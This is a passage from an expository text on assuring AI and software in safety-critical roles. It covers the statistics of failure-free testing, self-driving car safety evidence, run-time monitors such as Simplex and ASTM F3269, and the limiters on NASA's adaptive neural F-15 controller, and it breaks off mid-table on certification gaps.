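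The 85.8% comes from a selected set of questions, so it does not estimate how reliable models are on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They then dropped 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key and similar faults. People got 90.8% of the final original questions right, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

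The variants provide the clearest evidence against inferring too much from one test question. In most families where one of the 12 best models made any error, it failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave only 11 wrong answers in total on the other three variants, which reviewers had checked to make sure they followed the same logic.

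## Keeping AI out of critical roles, or limiting the damage it can do

A model that answers 97% of easy questions correctly can be useful in an office, but aircraft controls that failed on 3% of flights would be unacceptable. Sceptics conclude that developers should keep AI out of any role where a rare failure could kill people. Others would allow it in some of these roles, provided that a much simpler system can overrule it in time.

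### The case for keeping AI out

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He sent eight essays with his resignation letter, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), one of which was about AI. Parnas had seen outstanding programs do things that used to require human intelligence, but he thought the best of them relied on ordinary scientific methods. The AI essay criticized the rule-based technique behind expert systems.

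Rushby quotes Parnas's complaint in this essay that adding a rule for each new case usually produces a program that people understand poorly and can hardly predict. Parnas also calls the rules that developers get by studying people "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Rushby's quotation leaves out Parnas's remark that he trusts such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones, because "one never knows when the program will fail". Rushby accepted the challenge and wrote that, without compelling evidence that AI software is trustworthy, people should not use it in many places where it would otherwise bring great benefit.

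Parnas was writing about rules, but developers of neural networks often respond to failures similarly. They collect more examples of the case that went wrong, add them to the training data and retrain. They can't point to the rule they have added, so his complaint applies to them at least as strongly.

Removing every bug would not be enough either. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) define a planning program's reliability as the chance that it plans and carries out a response before a deadline. They point out that a program can fail to do this even after its developers have corrected all the mistakes in the code. It may, for instance, still be searching for a plan when time runs out.

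AI is easier to keep out of a critical role if something simpler can do the job. Parnas thought something simpler could do the job of XCON, the program that configured computers for Digital, because engineers had built those computers from well-understood parts. Rushby cites a psychology study in which Dawes and Corrigan compared ways of predicting the grades of students at the University of Oregon. Expert judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that added up the same clues with equal weights reached 0.60, and even formulas with random weights averaged 0.51. Such a formula takes one line of code, and every classical method works on it. But it needs each clue to point in the same direction whatever the others are, so it can predict grades but can't recognize an animal in a photograph.

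Airline pilots raise a similar objection today. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, told the trade publisher Halldale for its *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems were unsuitable for safety-related work in aviation. The statement comes almost word for word from *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper that ECA wrote with IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. The paper defines black boxes as systems "whose inputs, processing, and decision-making cannot be understood or traced" and rejects them for equipment on aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. The two associations also ask regulators to certify AI to the same standard as everything else, and developers to build systems that offer the pilot options, show a confidence level for each, and let the pilot override them. The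 summary published with the paper on 12 December 2025, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), insists on full human control in all operations.

The demand for a single standard is hard to dispute. The ban on black boxes is more debatable, since nobody can trace the workings of a pilot's brain either. But airlines have decades of accident records for human pilots and know a good deal about how people fail, while they have nothing comparable for neural networks.

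The European regulator, EASA, partly agrees with the pilots. It told Halldale that its proposed rules would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that 2035 is the earliest EASA expects to approve systems that work as partners with people, and 2050 the earliest for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

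### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system has never failed in testing. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good once $n$ is more than about 30.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
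|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in its ten meningitis cases, but a program that missed one in 10% of patients would have had about a 35% chance of doing the same.

The formula also works for hours of operation if each hour counts as a case. Regulators commonly ask that failures which could destroy an airliner happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and a single failure would increase the hours needed by more than half.

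This calculation assumes, in the system's favor, that the test conditions match real use, that every hour carries the same risk, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody changes the software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its strictest level but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

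One objection is that the calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking abundant precautions, and that it is better to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

The difference can be large. Say engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and think that if it does have one, it will fail about once in 100,000 hours. They then run it for 100,000 hours without a failure. A faulty controller would survive that long with probability $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the chance that this one is faulty falls from 10% to

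$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.37}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.37} \approx 4\%.$$

The expected failure rate is now about 4 in 10 million hours. Without the prior confidence, the same test gives a weaker upper bound of 3 in 100,000 hours. The engineers don't need to know how often a fault would cause a failure, because once in 100,000 hours is close to the worst case. A more frequent failure would probably have shown up in the test, and a rarer one would do less harm.

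However, the whole improvement depends on the 90% confidence. A proof or a careful reading of the code could justify that confidence in a small conventional program. It is hard to see what could justify it for a neural network that recognizes objects, since experience suggests that such networks nearly always get some inputs wrong.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA engineers, gives the fullest version of the statistical argument. It considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, and examines three ways a developer might try to show that the software meets this requirement.

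The most direct way to test whether a system meets the requirement is to run many copies until some of them fail. A system that only just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait about 114 years for one failure. If the test wrongly rejects a good system only 5% of the time, it still has more than a 50% chance of accepting a system ten times worse. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 2%, but takes 342 years.

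Butler and Finelli test whether developers could extrapolate a program's reliability from how much it improves as they find and fix bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth, and each fix cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of its previous value. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure rate of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug.

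The last hope is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together on a fraction

$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

of runs. At one run per second this is about one failure in 100 million hours, and testers can establish a rate of one in a million for each version in a reasonable time. Without independence, though, the chance of failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

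It is sensible to assume that hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies fails independently, but much less sensible to assume this of separately written programs, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testers also cannot confirm independence for very reliable software. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely end without a joint failure.

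Butler and Finelli treat the software as a black box and assume a constant chance of failure per input, so failure times follow an exponential distribution. The constant rate makes the problem easier, since a rate that changed during a flight would need testing at every stage. The black-box assumption matters more, because it excludes evidence from inside the program, such as a proof, from the calculation. They accept that people will have to use reasoning rather than experiment to choose between methods such as formal proof and redundancy.

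They also mention an exception that applies to some expert systems. If software handles only one input a day and a tester can run ten inputs a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. The test still requires correct answers for more than 400 million inputs, far too many for a panel of specialists to supply, but a computer can sometimes generate them. Rushby suggests testing a program that diagnoses electrical circuits by inserting a fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, giving the resulting symptoms to the program, and checking whether it finds the fault. This method needs no human judge, but it tests the program only on faults that the model can represent.

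Butler and Finelli's argument applies equally to the conventional flight software on aircraft that carry millions of passengers a day, so the statistics alone don't justify treating AI differently. Different treatment is justified only because the classical methods work so badly on neural networks that developers have to rely far more on testing.

### Self-driving cars

Cars have to meet a much easier standard than aircraft because people tolerate many deaths on the road. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or roughly 270 times the rate of one per billion hours.

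It is still a low rate to demonstrate. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The middle row of this table extends their calculation to a fleet that has one death:

| What the test would show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
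|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, with one death during the test | 435 million | 20 years |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to establish safety with respect to injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths, developers could not establish safety by test driving before they put cars on sale.

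Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly as far as the first row of the table requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers. The gap is too large to be explained by luck, since even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate.

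Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate comparison for them. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would have occurred over the same distance, too few to show much about whether Waymo is safer or less safe. The failure-free calculation no longer applies, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including a driverless Waymo, in a fatal crash. The human figures include every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include that one.

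Waymo also calculated the benchmark itself, although it used public crash reports. According to an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few miles of data.

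To make the comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had to reconcile federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of crashes reported to the police. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. IIHS says that only 22% of the 736 relevant reports described a crash that a person would probably have reported. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

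In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Later figures have largely settled the question in Waymo's favour for injuries, at least where its cars drive, but it remains open for deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

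Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so it had to decide that the cars were ready before that evidence existed. Its record therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock. Waymo calls the figures "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by other methods.

Testing is far better at exposing a bad system than at certifying a good one. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. A regulator can reject a system with results this poor without hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

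### "How badly can it fail?"

If nobody can show that a complicated system almost never makes mistakes, engineers can try to limit the harm its mistakes do. Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, argues that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. This applies most obviously where lives are at stake, but also wherever the harm from a failure is out of proportion to the everyday benefit. He adds that even for conventional software, experts were still debating whether the best techniques for making a system work well were also the best for showing that it could not fail badly.

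Rushby's longer report of the same year applies the question to writing requirements. He separates service requirements, such as the format of the output, from competency requirements, such as diagnosing a machine's faults as well as the factory's own experts do. The NASA and IBM team that later worked in mission control made the same distinction. Rushby accepts that competency requirements may have to stay vague.

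He then distinguishes the desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, from the minimum competency, which is how badly it is allowed to perform. His example is AALPS, a program developed at his institute, SRI, to plan how the US Army loads tanks, helicopters and other equipment into transport aircraft. The desired competency is a nearly optimal loading plan, which is hard to define and even harder to check. The minimum competency is that the aircraft stays balanced at every stage while the crew drops the equipment by parachute. A separate program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity.

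The check is simple enough to do by hand. Take an aircraft that weighs 40 tonnes and balances at a point marked 0, with a limit of 1 metre either way. It carries two 10-tonne vehicles, one 4 metres behind that point and the other 4 metres ahead. Each vehicle leaves by a ramp 8 metres behind the point, and the rear one goes first. The centre of gravity is the sum of each weight times its position, divided by the total weight:

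| Stage | Calculation | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles in place | $(10 \times 4 - 10 \times 4)/60$ | 0 |
| Rear vehicle on the ramp | $(10 \times 8 - 10 \times 4)/60$ | 0.67 m behind |
| Rear vehicle dropped | $(-10 \times 4)/50$ | 0.8 m ahead |
| Front vehicle on the ramp | $(10 \times 8)/50$ | 1.6 m behind |

The aircraft is balanced at take-off, but the plan is dangerous because the last vehicle makes the tail too heavy on its way out. The checking program finds this problem without any information about how the planner works, so the planner could be a set of rules, a neural network or an army officer working by hand.

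Rushby thought that whether people accepted AI in critical roles might depend on precise minimum requirements and evidence that systems met them. He expected these requirements to be easiest to write for programs that optimise something, where a valid solution is much easier to recognise than the best one. The minimum is less clear for a program that diagnoses faults.

### How a run-time monitor works

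The loading program produces its plan on the ground, so if the check fails, the army can ask for another plan. A controller that acts every second leaves no time for that. Engineers can instead use a run-time monitor, a simple, checked program that monitors a complex one and overrides it when it reaches a limit. NASA used limits of this general kind when it flew neural networks in its F-15.

Suppose the waterworks lets a neural network decide when to pump water into a tank. The network has learned to use cheap electricity and to predict how much water people will need, but nobody can prove much about it. The waterworks mainly wants to be sure that the tank never overflows. The arrangement has four parts:

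1. The untrusted controller is the network, which normally runs the pump.
2. The simple controller does nothing except switch the pump off. Engineers can check it completely.
3. The switching rule compares the water level with a threshold every 10 seconds and gives the simple controller command if the level is too high.
4. The recovery margin is the distance between the threshold and the top of the tank. It has to be large enough for the simple controller to succeed.

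The engineers calculate the margin from the worst case. The tank overflows at a level of $H = 5$ metres. With the pump at full power, the water rises by at most $r = 2$ millimetres per second. The monitor checks every $\Delta = 10$ seconds, the pump takes up to $T = 60$ seconds to run down, and the level sensor may read up to $e = 5$ centimetres too low. The threshold is

$$H - r(\Delta + T) - e = 5 - 0.14 - 0.05 = 4.81 \text{ metres}.$$

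This is enough even if the sensor reads just under 4.81 metres, so that the monitor does nothing. The true level could then be almost 4.86 metres. By the next check, 10 seconds later, it could be almost 4.88 metres, and the monitor cuts the power. The water can rise another 12 centimetres while the pump runs down, which brings it to just under 5 metres.

This proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, has random weights, or always commands full power. The engineers have to check a sensor, a switch and a pump instead of millions of weights.

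They also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the network resumed as soon as the level fell below 4.81 metres, it might immediately command full power again, and the pump would switch on and off all day. A lower threshold, such as 4.5 metres, avoids this.

The monitor also greatly reduces the testing needed. If a network at a different plant gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails to stop one such command in a million, accidents happen once in a billion hours. Testers can measure the network's rate in a few months, and they can try the monitor on three million simulated commands or prove it correct. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does than at other times, so Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here too. If both systems read the same sensor and its reading freezes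 at half full, the network may keep pumping as the tank fills, and the monitor will not detect the problem.

### Simplex and the ASTM standard

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted to let engineers install new control software on a running machine without the risk that a bug would wreck the machine. The new software has control during normal operation, and an older, simpler controller takes over if the machine gets close to an unsafe state.

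For most machines a single threshold like the water level isn't enough. Consider a pole balancing on a cart that runs along a short track. A simple controller can rescue a pole that leans by 5 degrees if the cart is in the middle of the track, but may run out of track if the cart is near the end. The switching rule therefore has to consider position, angle and speed together. Engineers describe all of these by a list of numbers $x$ and look for a recovery region of the form

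$$x^{\mathsf T} P x \le 1,$$

where $P$ is a table of numbers that they calculate from the physics of the machine. They choose it so that every state in the region is safe, and so that the left-hand side always falls when the simple controller is in charge. A machine that starts inside the region then stays inside. The monitor has to switch before the untrusted controller can push the machine out, which again requires a margin for delays.

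Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example from commercial aviation. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The plane can therefore benefit from new software while relying for safety on old software with a long record of service.

This division of labour follows advice that NASA researchers gave about conventional systems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A network of a hundred million weights is unsuited to formal verification, but engineers can design the system so that the proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

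The standards body ASTM International adopted the approach for drones in 2017, in standard F3269, and extended it to other aircraft in 2021 under the name "run-time assurance". Engineers following it have to make the monitor, the switch and the recovery function as trustworthy as the danger requires. The complex function can then meet less strict requirements.

In 2020 Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues reported a demonstration based on the 2017 version. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft had strayed from the runway's centre line. Several monitors of different types checked for danger, and the team generated some of the critical software by a method that also proves it correct. The aircraft stayed safe even when the network was defective. The demonstration shows that the parts of the standard can work together with a real learned component,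 but it doesn't provide a failure rate, and taxiing is an easy case because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

Stronger evidence comes from a monitor whose untrusted controller is a human. Since 2014 many American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system to prevent collisions with the ground. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system waits until the last moment because pilots would switch off one that interfered with normal low flying. Too large a recovery margin can therefore make a monitor useless, even though it seems safer.

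### Measurable dangers and safe fallbacks

A monitor can only act on a danger that it can measure. Aircraft and factories have many of these, such as height, speed, pressure and temperature. Often the monitor can avoid the hardest part of the problem. A radar, for instance, can measure the distance to a large object ahead without identifying it. A car doing 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs

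$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, plus some distance for delays, whether the object is a moose or a parked truck. The radar may also react to a metal sign over the road, so the monitor will sometimes brake for nothing, and a sudden stop in fast traffic is dangerous in itself.

The measurements are also reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. If the waterworks later installs a second pump, the water could rise at 4 millimetres per second. With the old threshold of 4.81 metres, the level could then reach 5.14 metres, and the tank would overflow even though the monitor worked as designed. Engineers have to repeat the calculation whenever the equipment changes, just as they would repeat their tests.

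Each monitor also prevents only the harm that its designers thought of. The one at the waterworks doesn't stop the network from letting the tank run dry during a fire. A second monitor could switch the pump on when the level gets too low, and it would never conflict with the first, because a tank can't be too full and too empty at once. Monitors on an aircraft can conflict, because it may need to climb to avoid a hill and descend to avoid another aircraft. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which warning takes priority, and on airliners it is the warning about the ground.

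The other requirement is a safe fallback. A pump can stop, and a fighter high enough above the ground can pull up. A car's usual fallback is to stop or pull over, which is normally sensible but can be disastrous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

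The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want the human to be the fallback, and ask that pilots be able to override any automation that uses input from AI. This works well when the pilot has time to understand the problem, and people can handle situations that no designer foresaw. However, the associations also warn that pilots who rely too heavily on automation may neglect their own senses, which would make them a worse fallback. Humans are also too slow to respond to some dangers, as the F-16 system shows.

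Run-time monitors are therefore a good answer to the sceptics for a controller with a few well-understood physical limits, but a much weaker one for a system that gives advice. If engineers at the waterworks put their questions to an expert system or a chatbot, the waterworks could still block a few specific recommendations, such as running a pump above its rated pressure. However, most bad advice doesn't exceed a limit that an instrument can measure. If the system blames a worn bearing for vibration that comes from a crooked shaft, no sensor will detect the mistake. Withholding an answer isn't a safe fallback either, because the pump may fail while the engineers wait.

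## Whether evidence survives when the system keeps changing

The monitor on the waterworks' tank stays valid no matter how much the neural network behind it changes, because its calculation does not depend on any assumptions about the network. Most evidence is less durable. For example, the single correction that silenced the network's alarm for two pumps also made its old test results outdated.

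Engineers disagree about whether evidence for one version of a system still holds after the system changes. Some hold that every change voids the earlier evidence, so engineers must verify the new version before anyone relies on it. This would rule out software that learns in use, which can change many times a second. Others think engineers can verify the process that makes the changes. If they showed that no change it can make will break a particular requirement, the evidence for that requirement would also cover future versions.

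### Adding rules to MYCIN and XCON

Builders of expert systems faced this problem whenever they added a rule. MYCIN's developers had assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 book, they admit that this assumption was wrong.

Suppose the waterworks' expert system uses MYCIN's formula to combine the evidence for each explanation. In an old case it correctly diagnosed a worn bearing, which scored 0.6 against 0.5 for a crooked shaft. A developer now adds a sensible rule that a noisy coupling supports a crooked shaft with a score of 0.3. The pump in the old case had a noisy coupling, so the score for a crooked shaft rises to $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, which is higher than the 0.6 for a worn bearing. The system now gets the old case wrong, although the developer didn't change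 the rules about bearings.

*The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after each change. The MYCIN team built this into a loop. The expert proposed a change, a programmer made it and reran old cases, and the two discussed any problems. The expert then tried new cases until something went wrong, and the loop began again. The team could run many cases overnight, and the program recorded every difference in the advice.

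This is regression testing, as in the library fines example, but the results are harder to interpret. A changed fine is nearly always a mistake, but a changed prescription may be an improvement, so someone with medical knowledge has to review it. The test cases can also miss errors that a new rule introduces. If the rule breaks 1% of all cases, a random set of 100 test cases will include none of the affected ones about 37% of the time.

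XCON, the program that configured computers for Digital, shows how much work constant change can involve. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Any changed rule might interact with thousands of others. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after Digital put the program into service.

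Much of this change came from outside the program, because Digital kept releasing new products. A frozen XCON would have kept passing its old tests while becoming useless for new computers. Freezing software preserves evidence that it meets its specification, but evidence that it meets users' needs still goes out of date as those needs change.

XCON continued to perform satisfactorily through all these changes, but changing it became harder. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, which required developers to group rules by task and state each rule's role. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still rewriting XCON in it, so they could not measure how much work it saved.

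### The two network designs on the F-15

XCON changed only when a programmer changed it, but NASA wanted a flight controller that would change itself within seconds if an aircraft lost part of a wing or a rudder jammed.

Ordinary flight controllers already adjust to speed and altitude through gain scheduling. Engineers calculate settings for many flight conditions and test each one, and the computer picks the settings that match the current condition. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that this works because the controller is an ordinary fixed controller in each condition. It doesn't work for damage, because an aircraft can be damaged in infinitely many ways and nobody can store settings for them all.

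NASA's test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones. Engineers could imitate damage by making the canards respond wrongly. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe the early design, which had two kinds of neural network.

One neural network was pre-trained, using a model of the aircraft, to supply stability coefficients, which describe how strongly the aircraft reacts to a given movement. The engineers fixed its weights before flight, so they could check it much like other software. They were to confirm that no weight had changed during loading, compare the coefficients with valid ranges, and look for sudden jumps between points with wind-tunnel data.

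The other network learned in flight to correct for the difference between the stored coefficients and estimates from the aircraft's sensors. Mackall and colleagues give long checklists for the pre-trained network but leave most of the verification of online learning to further research.

The second-generation design applied learning more directly. The conventional part of the controller used a model of the healthy aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's command. A damaged aircraft would roll, pitch or turn differently from the model. According to Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, the network learned during flight to produce a correction that reduced this difference. Its output was a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and learning changed only the weights.

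### The stability argument

The most ambitious way to verify such a controller is to prove that its learning can never make the aircraft unstable. Engineers usually attempt this with Lyapunov's method. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe it as an energy analysis in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. A ball in a bowl can't climb out if its total energy never increases. For a controller, engineers define a quantity that behaves like energy and show that it never increases either.

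A very simple controller is enough to show the steps. Let $x$ be the error in an aircraft's roll rate, in degrees per second. After some damage, the error grows by itself, and the controller opposes it with a correction of strength $k$. The learning rule increases $k$ for as long as there is any error:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x - kx, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = x^2.$$

The invented energy has to be positive except at the desired state, where it is zero. A suitable choice is

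$$V = x^2 + (k-3)^2.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x^2(2-k) + 2x^2(k-3) = -2x^2.$$

This is negative whenever there is an error, so $V$ keeps falling until the error has died away. The controller does not need the severity of the damage as an input. Similar proofs work for other severities, with a different number in place of the 3.

The proof is correct, but it omits much of what a pilot would want to know. If the error starts at 1 and $k$ at 0, the error more than doubles, to 2.2, before it shrinks. The proof doesn't establish how long the error takes to shrink. The final value of $k$ is 4.2, but any value above 2 would have stabilised the aircraft, so there is no single correct value to test the learned one against.

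Faster learning lowers the peak error but makes the aircraft more sensitive to control delays. If $k$ rises ten times as fast, the error peaks at only 1.2, but $k$ ends at 5.7. Real controls respond after a delay, and a strong correction that arrives late can push the aircraft the wrong way. The aircraft stays stable for delays up to 0.29 seconds when $k$ is 4.2, but only up to 0.23 seconds when $k$ is 5.7.

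*Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) warns about this loss of tolerance and a related problem called parameter drift. In the example, $x^2$ is never negative, so $k$ can only rise. Every gust causes a small error and raises $k$ slightly, until an aircraft that was flying well begins to oscillate. Designers can prevent this by capping $k$ or letting it decay, but the aircraft then follows the pilot's commands less closely.

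Jacklin adds that a Lyapunov proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft for every condition of interest. Damage changes the aircraft, so the proof is least reliable in the situation the controller is meant to handle. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the F-15 team tried to prove stability by Lyapunov's method, but the result "was not conclusive".

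### Checks on learning and confidence

Without a general proof, engineers had to check the learning in other ways. Jacklin and colleagues want evidence that the learning settles on a good answer, does so fast enough, and stays stable on the way. An aircraft, for example, may need useful learning within a few seconds. Depending on where it started, a learning program can get stuck at an answer that is better than all nearby ones but much worse than the best one.

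Santhanam, an engineer, responds that adaptive software is still deterministic, so it will behave the same way every time if it has the same starting point and inputs. Jacklin and colleagues accept this, but note that a controller may have to restart in mid-flight, so testers can't assume it will always start from the same place.

A controller can also start fitting sensor noise when it is flying well, because once the error is close to zero, there is almost nothing else to learn from. Engineers can switch learning off when the error is small, or keep moving the controls slightly to produce useful data. Both fixes are easy to try in a simulator but hard to verify by analysis.

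NASA developed a confidence tool for the F-15 that estimates how uncertain the network's output is. Gupta and colleagues tested it in a simulator, at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The confidence interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply when a canard failed, and narrowed again as the pilot's next commands gave the network data to learn from. A wide interval is a useful warning that the correction should not yet be trusted, but a narrow one is weaker evidence because it shows only that the network has settled.

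In the same simulations, the network noticeably reduced the lurch in pitch when the canards responded in the wrong direction, but it made almost no difference when they responded too strongly in the right direction. Even after training, the damaged aircraft was less responsive than the healthy one, with a delay of about 0.026 seconds instead of 0.005.

### Limits and results in flight

The F-15 team ended up verifying the limits on the network instead of its learning. The conventional controller ran on four redundant computers, while the network ran on one. Burken and Larson explain that the team assumed this computer could send the most extreme wrong command at any moment. Even then, the disturbance could not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways (1 g is the pull of gravity), and no manoeuvre could exceed 80% of the structural load limit.

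Two monitors on the redundant computers enforced this, checking 80 times a second. The "floating limiter" kept a moving window around the network's commands. Inside the window, the network could change its commands at any speed. At the edge, the limiter slowed the change and started a counter. If the counter ran out, or the command reached a fixed outer limit, the system disconnected the network and faded back to the conventional controller over one second. The other monitor estimated the load at 40 points on the airframe and disconnected the network if the load at any point exceeded its design limit.

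The evidence for these monitors stays valid as the network learns, for the same reason as with the monitor on the waterworks' tank. The testers could feed in the worst possible error and check that the aircraft stayed within its limits, whatever the network's weights were. However, this shows only that the network couldn't do much harm. A damaged aircraft may need a large, rapid correction, which a limiter strict enough for safety may block.

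The floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. This confirms that the protection worked in flight, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the commands that triggered it were dangerous and how many would have helped. Nguyen also mentions pilot-induced oscillations in the programme, which occur when a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and reinforce each other. With an adaptive controller, the pilot and the network are both learning to fly the same aircraft, and a stability proof that leaves out the pilot can't rule out harmful interactions between them.

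### Certification gaps for adaptive control

A research aircraft can fly with limits like these, but an airliner needs certification. In the United States, the accepted way to certify flight software was to follow DO-178B, an industry standard that DO-178C replaced in 2011. Jacklin judged only six of 25 topics in DO-178B to be harder for adaptive software: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the life-cycle records and the overall certification plan. Code standards, configuration control and most of the rest were no harder than usual.

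Nguyen groups the missing pieces into five gaps:

| Gap | Why learning makes it harder | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The usual measures of stability assume that the controller's settings don't change | New measures, and a clear statement of when the adaptive part may act |
| Stability | Proofs depend on a model that damage can invalidate, and give no time limit | Better analysis, and programs that search simulations for unstable conditions |
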